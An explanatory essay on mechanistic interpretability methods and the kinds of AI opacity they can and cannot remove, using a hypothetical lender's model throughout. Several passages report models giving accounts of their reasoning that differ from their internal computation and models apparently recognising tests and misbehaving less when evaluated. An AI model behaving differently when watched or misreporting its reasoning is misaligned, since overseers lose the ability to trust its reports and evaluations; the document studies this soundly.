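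Søgaard disagrees with Stein and Raidl about training records. He writes that what led a network to learn its function is accessible only with its training history, while they argue that even full access leaves much unexplained. They differ partly because they ask different questions. Researchers could use a record to trace how particular weights arose and still not know why networks in general learn as they do. Even if Stein and Raidl are right that some learning opacity is permanent, the finished network need not stay opaque. Researchers could in principle find out how the lender's network produces a refusal without learning why training gave it those weights.

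## What does mechanistic interpretability uncover, and how?

A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a loan file, but the numbers it computes along the way, called activations, differ from file to file. Researchers want to know what these activations represent and how earlier ones produce later ones.

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* copies information from some tokens to others, and a set of neurons processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

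### Why single neurons are hard to read

An obvious first step is to record when a neuron is active and look for what those occasions have in common. This often fails in language models because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, as in the distributed representations that Humphreys described. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called *superposition*, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons.

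Suppose two neurons in the lender's language model help represent three things. A card balance activates only neuron A, a street address activates only neuron B, and a missed payment activates both in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. If neuron A's activation is 3 and neuron B's is 4, neither number shows whether the file mentions a missed payment.

### Rewriting activity as a few features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It learns a long list of features, each of which is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons. For every token it gives each feature a strength of zero or more, then adds up the patterns in those strengths to rebuild the original activity. In the simplest version, training makes this quantity small:

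‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here x is the original activity, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i (scaled to length 1) and aᵢ is that feature's strength. The squared term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activity. The other term penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets how heavily. Søgaard's formula for a good summary of a network has the same form, with one penalty for error and another for size.

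If λ is 0.1, the autoencoder could describe the two neurons in any of these ways:

| Active features | Rebuilt activity | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Address at 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Card balance at 3, address at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Missed payment at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the descriptions rebuild the activity perfectly, and the penalty favours the one with a single feature. This choice assumes that only a few features are active at once. If the file contained a balance and an address but no missed payment, the autoencoder would still activate its missed-payment feature. Such accidental matches should be much rarer in real models, which have thousands of neurons, but the method always relies on this assumption.

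*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders for language. It found that the studies differ so much in their assumptions, aims and experimental settings that it is hard to judge how well the method works.

### Putting a name to a feature

The autoencoder finds features but doesn't label them. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for a common subject. They may also check which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to produce. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and features in late layers tend to make particular words more likely, so both are fairly easy to label. The more abstract features in the middle layers are harder to label.

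The label researchers give a feature can be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues found many features that seemed to mean "say 'during'", but when they wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, no single feature was active on all of them. Each feature apparently stood for something narrower, perhaps one kind of context in which "during" comes next. A feature labeled "missed payment" might likewise respond only to missed card payments. A label can also be too narrow, as it would be if that feature responded to any sentence about lateness.

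### Changing a feature to see what happens

A feature's label, even if accurate, describes when the feature is active but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test this by changing the feature while the model is running and seeing whether the output changes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly produced "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities, or first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital.

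The researchers found that features for Texas were active even though the word "Texas" was not in the prompt. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed a group of features that promote the names of capitals, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

They then took the California features activated by a question about the state containing Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features while the model was answering the question about Dallas. The output became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state first, though Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

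Such interventions don't always work. In 25 poems, the researchers injected features for a rhyme word that the model had not chosen, and the next line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

### Tracing the steps behind one output

Researchers cannot test every possible chain among millions of features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues therefore developed *attribution graphs*, which map the main steps from one prompt to one output token and help researchers choose which interventions to try.

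A sparse autoencoder describes activity at one point in a model, but a graph must also show the computation between points. The researchers therefore replaced the autoencoder with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which has the same kind of sparse features but which they trained to reproduce what each layer's neurons contribute. A feature in one layer can contribute to all later layers. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a substitute model with more readable parts.

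In the graph, each node is an active feature, an input token or a possible output. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the weight between them for this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. Adding up everything that reaches "say Austin" gives its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total is above its threshold. So for a given prompt, the graph divides each feature's input exactly among its sources, as the points table divides a credit score.

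The researchers needed two simplifications to make the division exact. They recorded which tokens the attention mechanism had copied information from and treated that record as fixed. They also added *error nodes*, which have no interpretation, to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the smaller graph accounts for about 20 per cent less of the behaviour than the full one. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers group related features by hand before drawing the simplified diagrams in their papers.

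### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful test because the right answers are known and a feature can be checked on every case in a chosen range. Researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active, so they didn't have to guess each feature's meaning from a sample of texts.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path, of intermediate precision, narrows the range. A separate path handles only the final digits. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to give the model's answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest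 to 92.

Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for the pair of digits a *lookup table* feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. They explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a single feature responded directly to all pairs of numbers that add up to 5. Its input from two numbers is one amount for the first plus another for the second, which means that

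input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

For the feature to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input, measured from its threshold, would have to be positive in both cases. The left side would then be positive, so at least one term on the right would be too, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can respond to every sum of 5 and nothing else in one step.

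To check the graph, the researchers reversed the strength of one group of features at a time. When they reversed "ends in 6", the final-digit path collapsed and the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger than the evidence for any precise account of what the model does when one is disrupted.

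The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model apparently uses the same small table even when the text does not write out the sum.

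Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do it through a different process that gave it no access to the method it uses.

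The graph may be incomplete and have missed a carrying step. The answer of 98 doesn't rule this out, since 9 plus 9 also carries a 1. Even so, the model's account leaves out a large part of what it does. A model that used only the school method would not need features that estimate the whole sum as about 92, and those features affect the answer.

The short reason that the lender requests from its language model could be wrong in the same way. The model might give a missed payment as the reason only because refusal letters in its training text often do.

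### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including addition problems. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and that even their successful studies cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The substitute model also differs from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model by comparing the most likely next token in each version. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the tokens matched on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80 per cent confident, and prompts that it got wrong, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and by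 the researchers' measure it missed 21.7 per cent of what it was supposed to reproduce.

Error nodes close this gap for any one prompt, so the outputs match exactly. But two systems can reach the same output in different ways, so the researchers also made the same change to the activity in both and compared the effects. These were reasonably similar one layer later but differed more over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

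Some failures result from treating attention as fixed. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that come after "(B)", which explains how the model produced the letter but not how it identified 1945 as correct. A graph of a loan refusal could similarly connect "refuse" to the missed payment without explaining why the attention mechanism picked out that line of the file.

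Researchers can also mislabel features. Even in arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary texts alone. They took the feature for adding 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually came next. They expect this problem to be worse in areas where nobody can list every case, which surely include creditworthiness.

### Networks built to have small circuits

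Some researchers prefer to train a network whose own parts are easier to read. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

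They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the network outside the circuit was frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely harmed performance on the circuit's task.

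One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two quantities from the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention in a later layer uses the first quantity to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces.

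Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability that were not designed to be readable. Correctly predicting a new error is a harder test of an explanation than accounting for a known answer.

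These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think it infeasible to build leading models this way. They chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work. To study existing models, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated the change into the ordinary one, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

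*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Researchers usually can't tell whether an autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody knows what the right ones are. *Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, supplies a language model with a known reference set of features, so researchers can compare the autoencoder's features against it.

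### Words that a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's vocabulary and ask which words its current activity makes it likely to produce, now or later. They call their tool the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they work out how a small change in activity there would alter the activity in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

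J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activity in the middle layer and h_final is the activity in the last. Multiplying the current h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging captures what the activity tends to make the model say across many contexts, including words it won't produce in this one.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps put the expected new answer first 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

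The patterns that the lens detects make up at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but some kinds of processing depend heavily on them. The researchers used a different method to build patterns for the unstated steps in 90 questions, then split each pattern into the part that the lens detects and the rest. Swapping only the part that the lens detects changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent of cases, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the swap from affecting the lens patterns.

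Other processing bypasses these patterns. When the model was given a Spanish passage, its lens words included "Spanish". After the researchers swapped this for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to that between conscious and automatic processing in people, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

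They also removed the strongest lens patterns. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage nearly as well as before. It is not known whether a loan decision would depend on these patterns. If the lender's model sorts files the way it sorts film reviews, the lens might list "late" or "debt" even though those words had no effect on the refusal. Someone would have to swap them for other words and check whether the decision changed. The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that fit into one token, which excludes "missed payment".

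The explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public weights, so people without access to Anthropic's models can try the technique.

### Turning activity into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain a language model's activity in ordinary prose instead of lists of features. They train two copies of the model, one to describe a piece of activity in words and the other to rebuild the activity from the description. Both copies receive more reward for a better reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training and could mention details about a user, such as gender or occupation, that the text only implied. An examiner reviewing a lender would want to know whether its model had inferred an applicant's gender from the file.

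This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A sentence could help rebuild the activity and still mislead the reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

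The Anthropic team behind the addition study long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable check. The team also investigates particular incidents in which a model behaved badly. An explanation of one action is much closer to what a refused applicant wants than a complete description of the model.

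## Which kinds of opacity does mechanistic interpretability remove?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a network works when they already have its weights but still don't understand it. Their research therefore addresses opacity from scale, and by itself does nothing about opacity from secrecy or technical illiteracy. Finer taxonomies divide opacity from scale into several kinds, and the research works better on some of these than others.

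### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism, because the network's working parts form unplanned during training. They want researchers to find a network's *functional organisation*, meaning which parts matter to its behaviour, what each part does and how the parts work together.

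They think most tools for explaining AI can't provide this, because each tool answers one narrow kind of question. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it and ignored the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

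Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of neurons that detects curves in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Chris Olah and his colleagues first made pictures of what each neuron in the early layers responds to, and sorted the neurons into families. They then followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors and found that detectors of simple striped patterns feed line detectors, which feed the curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were responding only to a few particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with various colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did.

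The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, yet its algorithm can be described in a few sentences. Rebuilding the circuit from that description was a demanding test, since a network built from a mistaken description would probably have behaved differently. But curves are easier to study than creditworthiness, because researchers can draw as many curves as they like and everybody agrees on what counts as one.

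Kästner and Crook take the field's final goal to be a *holistic* explanation, which captures the whole functional structure of a trained network. The explanations that computer scientists call *global* may only summarise the whole model's behaviour. For example, a chart showing that the lender's model refuses fewer people as income rises would count as global, although it leaves out how the model uses income to reach a decision.

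### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations.

A *model-level* explanation covers only the neural network. For a language model, it explains why the network gives each possible next token its probability. It doesn't cover the surrounding software, which may choose between tokens, call other programs or combine several models.

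An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen, gives a causal explanation that refers to something physicists don't believe in. Likewise, an explanation of the lender's model must refer to patterns that are present in the model. LIME's short weighted list fails this condition because the model never builds such a list.

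An explanation is *causal-mechanistic* if it traces, without gaps, how each step produces the next. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but omits the steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" appeals to a law instead of tracing the steps. A causal-mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion is that heat makes its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average space between them and so makes the rod longer.

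Finally, an explanation is *falsifiable* if some experiment could show that it is wrong. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket-counting was falsifiable because it predicted that very long lists would cause errors.

These conditions require more than correct predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1 was faithful only in the first sense, since carrying the 1 gives the right sum but doesn't match the paths researchers found inside the model.

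### From circuits to the taxonomies

Circuit researchers seek both Creel's functional transparency (knowing the algorithm) and her structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out). In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes two tasks that correspond fairly well to these. *Functional decomposition* breaks a behaviour into smaller jobs, and *localisation* finds the parts of the network that do each job. The curve research succeeded at both tasks for one small part of one network.

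This also suggests that, for a neural network, Creel's structural transparency could mean knowing which groups of weights carry out each step of the algorithm it learned, since the network has no code for that algorithm in the usual sense. Researchers can't match weights to steps before they have identified the steps, so they have to achieve the two kinds of transparency together.

An attribution graph gives part of Creel's run transparency, because it traces one output from one file. But the graph runs only from the tokens in the file to the scores for the next token. Suppose the lender's model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.6 and "accept" a probability of 0.4, and the lender's software picks between them at random in those proportions. The graph could help explain why the probability of refusal was 0.6, but someone would need a record of the random choice to explain why this applicant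 was refused when another with an identical file got a loan.

Inference-opacity is harder to remove, because Søgaard's definition requires a general explanation. A circuit tested on many files comes closer to this than a graph of a single refusal. Kästner and Crook also want generalisable findings, because only these would help people anticipate what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs.

To remove representational opacity, researchers must establish what a network's internal patterns of activity represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. For the lender's model, researchers could check whether a pattern appears when files list a missed payment, whether removing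 it makes the model worse at its task, and whether inserting it while the model processes a file with no missed payments makes the model treat that applicant as a late payer. If all three checks succeed, researchers have good reason to say that the pattern represents a missed payment.

The checks work only if somebody has thought of the right meaning to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that affect a model's behaviour but that humans can't understand even with help. If models rely heavily on such concepts, much of their representational opacity is permanent. The field depends on the assumption that they don't. The strong form of this assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a sufficiently comparable intelligence, and the weak form is that they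 can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and say that a convincing case against the weak one should make researchers reconsider their direction.

Kästner and Crook are more confident. They point out that scientists invent new concepts all the time, and that biologists have learned to describe many systems that once seemed strange. That is encouraging, but the history of biology mostly records the concepts people managed to invent, so we can't easily tell from it how often they failed.

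### Suppose the research were finished

Suppose researchers had solved all these problems and could describe any network accurately, in terms that people can grasp. Using their methods on the lender's language model, they find that a missed payment in the refused applicant's file activates one feature and the card balance activates another. Together these activate a feature for unreliable borrowers, which makes "refuse" more likely than "accept". The model uses the same circuit for thousands of other files, and researchers have confirmed every step by experiment.

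For an expert who has this description, the model no longer has functional, structural, representational or inference-opacity. Kästner and Crook expect that researchers who understand an opaque system this well may be able to rebuild it as a transparent one. The lender could then replace its model with a set of written rules.

However, the vendor that owns the model could refuse to publish the description. It would be much easier to publish than billions of weights, but also much easier for a competitor to copy. The vendor could no longer claim that nobody knows how the model works, so withholding the description would clearly be a choice. In Burrell's terms, the model's opacity would then come from secrecy rather than scale.

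Even if the vendor published the circuit, most applicants would need help to read it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and places mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Someone would have to translate the circuit into plain language and decide what to leave out. Kästner and Crook note that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. Finished research would make this belief true and might justify the applicant's trust, but the applicant could trust an expert's explanation without understanding it.

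The description also wouldn't reveal that the missed payment never happened. The feature for missed payments would have worked correctly, because the file does list one. The error is in the file, so an expert could examine every activation in the model without finding it.

Training-opacity would also mostly remain, because a mechanistic description covers the finished weights, which many different training histories could have produced. Some researchers in the field do study how mechanisms develop during training, as Kästner and Crook mention. But knowing that a model has a feature for unreliable borrowers doesn't show which training texts led the model to connect such borrowers with missed payments.

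We also still wouldn't know whether people who miss a payment really are more likely to default. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an argument that could help, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's defence of science. They argue that neural networks' accurate predictions about cases they weren't trained on would be a miracle if their internal representations had nothing to do with the world, so the representations probably correspond, at least roughly, to real things.

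The argument is weak for this lender because its model has succeeded at predicting text, and a model can predict what people write about late payers whether or not it is true. Still, a finished description would indirectly reduce Sullivan's link uncertainty by showing the lender which pattern to test against its records of old loans.

The table sets out these results. "Expert" means someone who has both the weights and the finished description.

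| Kind of opacity | Would finished research remove it? | What else would people need? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No | Disclosure by the lender and the vendor |
| Technical illiteracy | No | A competent translator |
| Functional and structural | Yes, for an expert on the model | An account of the software around the model |
| Run | In part | A check of the file, and a log of any random choices or hardware faults |
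| Inference | Yes, for an expert | Nothing further |
| Representational | Yes, unless the model relies on alien concepts | New concepts, if people can form them |
| Training | Very little | The training data and history, and a better theory of learning |
| Link uncertainty | No, but it would show which link to test | Evidence about how borrowers behave |

The entries marked "yes" follow largely from the assumption that the research is finished, so they show what the field could achieve at best.

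### Research that needs the weights

Secrecy can also prevent the research from starting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that researchers know a model's weights and can intervene at any point inside it, as precisely as they like. Similarly, Kästner and Crook think networks will be easier to understand than brains because people know a network's architecture, training data and weights, and can perform any experiment on it.

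This describes a developer studying its own model. The lender in the example rents its model, so it can send in files and read the answers but can't record activations, suppress a feature or train a sparse autoencoder. A regulator or university researcher without access to the weights is in the same position. Even if the vendor published its findings, none of these outsiders could repeat the experiments.

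They could study a different language model whose weights are public. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will carry over from one model to another, partly because systems that perform the same difficult tasks efficiently may develop similar internal organisation. This is plausible for general skills such as arithmetic, but it is less useful for explaining a single refusal, because two models can both represent missed payments and still weight them very differently.

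Outsiders can learn a lot without the weights by changing the file and running the model again. In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's research, one participant told Marks, a researcher who has worked on sparse features, that such "black-box" methods can answer many questions about why a model does something, but may not be able to for much longer. This kind of testing removes almost no functional or structural opacity.

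### Do sparse features find what the model uses?

A sparse autoencoder makes a network's activity easier to read by rewriting it as a few features, but this helps only if the features match what the network uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results that cast doubt on whether they do. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples.

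The standard tool for this is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. The researchers compared linear probes with classifiers that used the autoencoder's features instead. They expected a classifier that relied on a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar requests better, but the linear probes did better. Because of this and related work, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

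*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion about other tasks. Autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading correlations and low-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. The paper doesn't rule out that autoencoders might be useful elsewhere.

DeepMind's team later explained its change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity from a few features, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow anyone to do. It gave up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and now chooses concrete tasks that show whether a method works. The team doesn't rule out achieving the larger aim eventually, but it thinks complete reverse-engineering is still far off and incomplete understanding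 has already been useful.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, uses a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic to argue that simple methods can work better than complicated ones. The model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They learned something important about the model, but most of its workings stayed as opaque as before. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda believes the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

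Marks disputes what the probe experiments show. He argues that even if an autoencoder divided a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might still do no better on unfamiliar requests. The experiments tested whether simple classifiers generalise well, which is a separate question from whether the features are right. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the change of strategy didn't rest on one experiment, since several other applications had also failed, the autoencoders missed some concepts altogether, and good uses shouldn't have been so hard to find.

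A probe and a feature might disagree because the model's concept differs slightly from the human one. A linear probe starts from a human label, so one trained on "missed payment" would find whatever in the model best matches the lender's label. The model might instead use a concept such as "short of money", and a feature that captured this would describe the model better but do worse on the lender's test. Another participant compared this to a general who recruits foreign soldiers with a slightly different idea of honour, and who needs to learn their idea to predict what they will do.

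This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that autoencoders find the model's own concepts. Researchers have to establish that by experiment, separately for each feature. The negative results are therefore stronger evidence against the hope of a complete list of a model's concepts than against particular circuits that experiments have supported, such as the one that links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin.

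### Two circuits for one refusal

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour. If so, a researcher who has found a circuit that reproduces the lender's refusals may have found only one of several conflicting explanations for them.

This can happen when a network does the same job twice. Suppose a missed payment activates two groups of features in the lender's model, one related to lateness and the other to debt. Each group adds 3 points towards refusal, and the model refuses any applicant with more than 2 points.

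| Groups left active | Points for refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | Refusal |
| Lateness only | 3 | Refusal |
| Debt only | 3 | Refusal |
| Neither | 0 | Loan |

A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that still produces the refusal could report the lateness group, and a colleague could report the debt group with equally good evidence. If each claims to have found the only cause, they contradict each other and both are wrong, because either group is enough to produce the refusal. They could discover this by switching off one group at a time and seeing that the applicant is still refused.

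Disagreements about how finely to divide up a network are harder to settle. One autoencoder may have a single feature for missed payments, while a larger one has separate features for missed card payments and missed rent. Williams and colleagues say that researchers lack a principled way to choose between such descriptions, and they think it is a mistake to assume that only one can be true. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and both descriptions can be true. On this view, the best description is the one that helps most with a particular purpose, such as predicting a model's behaviour or changing it.

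Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree, because they hold that each model has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given set of inputs, against which people can judge their own. But they also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on what that person already understands and wants to do, so the two positions are closer than they seem. A model can have many true descriptions at different levels of detail, but some descriptions are false at every level, such as the claim that switching off the lateness group would have produced a loan.

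Some questions have the same answer whichever circuit a researcher prefers. With a clean payment record, both groups in the example would be inactive and the applicant would get the loan. Experts could therefore know that the missed payment made the difference, even if rival circuits left them unsure how the model turned it into a refusal.

### Is a large network too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued more generally in 2025 that complex systems are hard to explain with this kind of account. A network's decisions might depend on so many small influences that any short description leaves most of them out.

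Suppose the lender's model rejects anyone with a risk score of 90 or more, and the applicant scores 100. Researchers understand one circuit, which responds to the missed payment and contributes 20 points. The other 80 points come from 4,000 features that add 0.02 points each. If researchers add 100 of these features to their description, they explain only 2 more points.

Williams and colleagues reject one version of the criticism, that the field is "reductionist". They point out that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that looking for them doesn't commit researchers to the lowest one. This is a good reply to that charge, but it doesn't guarantee that any level has a description that is both short and accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it may be difficult or even impossible to turn low-level explanations into higher-level ones.

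Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't have to study every parameter of a large model separately, because parameters form recurring patterns. Many of the curve detectors, for instance, do the same job for curves at different angles, so one description covers them all. If the 4,000 small features fell into ten such families, people could understand them. Kästner and Crook think networks divide into understandable parts to varying degrees, and that researchers can discover how far a network does so only by trying. They also acknowledge that the work is slow and expensive, and may be worth doing only where the stakes are high.

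One can also aim for a less exact interpretation. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Kästner and Crook likewise say a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

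An explanation that leaves out most of the computation can still show that the applicant's missed payment was decisive. The circuit that researchers understand contributes only 20 of the applicant's 100 points, but without those points the applicant would have scored 80 and got the loan.

An explanation showing that the missed payment was decisive can't establish that nothing else was. Suppose that 600 of the small features respond to the applicant's address and together add 12 points to the score. Without them, the score would have been 88, which is also low enough for a loan. Researchers who had studied only the missed payment would be right that it was decisive, but they wouldn't notice that the address was too. A partial explanation can therefore support the claim that an input mattered, but showing that the model doesn't use people's addresses requires accounting for almost everything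 it does.

### When another AI system writes the explanation

Researchers already use AI systems to label features and to describe a model's activity in prose, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Kästner and Crook mention automation as one way to handle very large models. With automation, it is unclear whether people understand the first model or merely depend on a second one.

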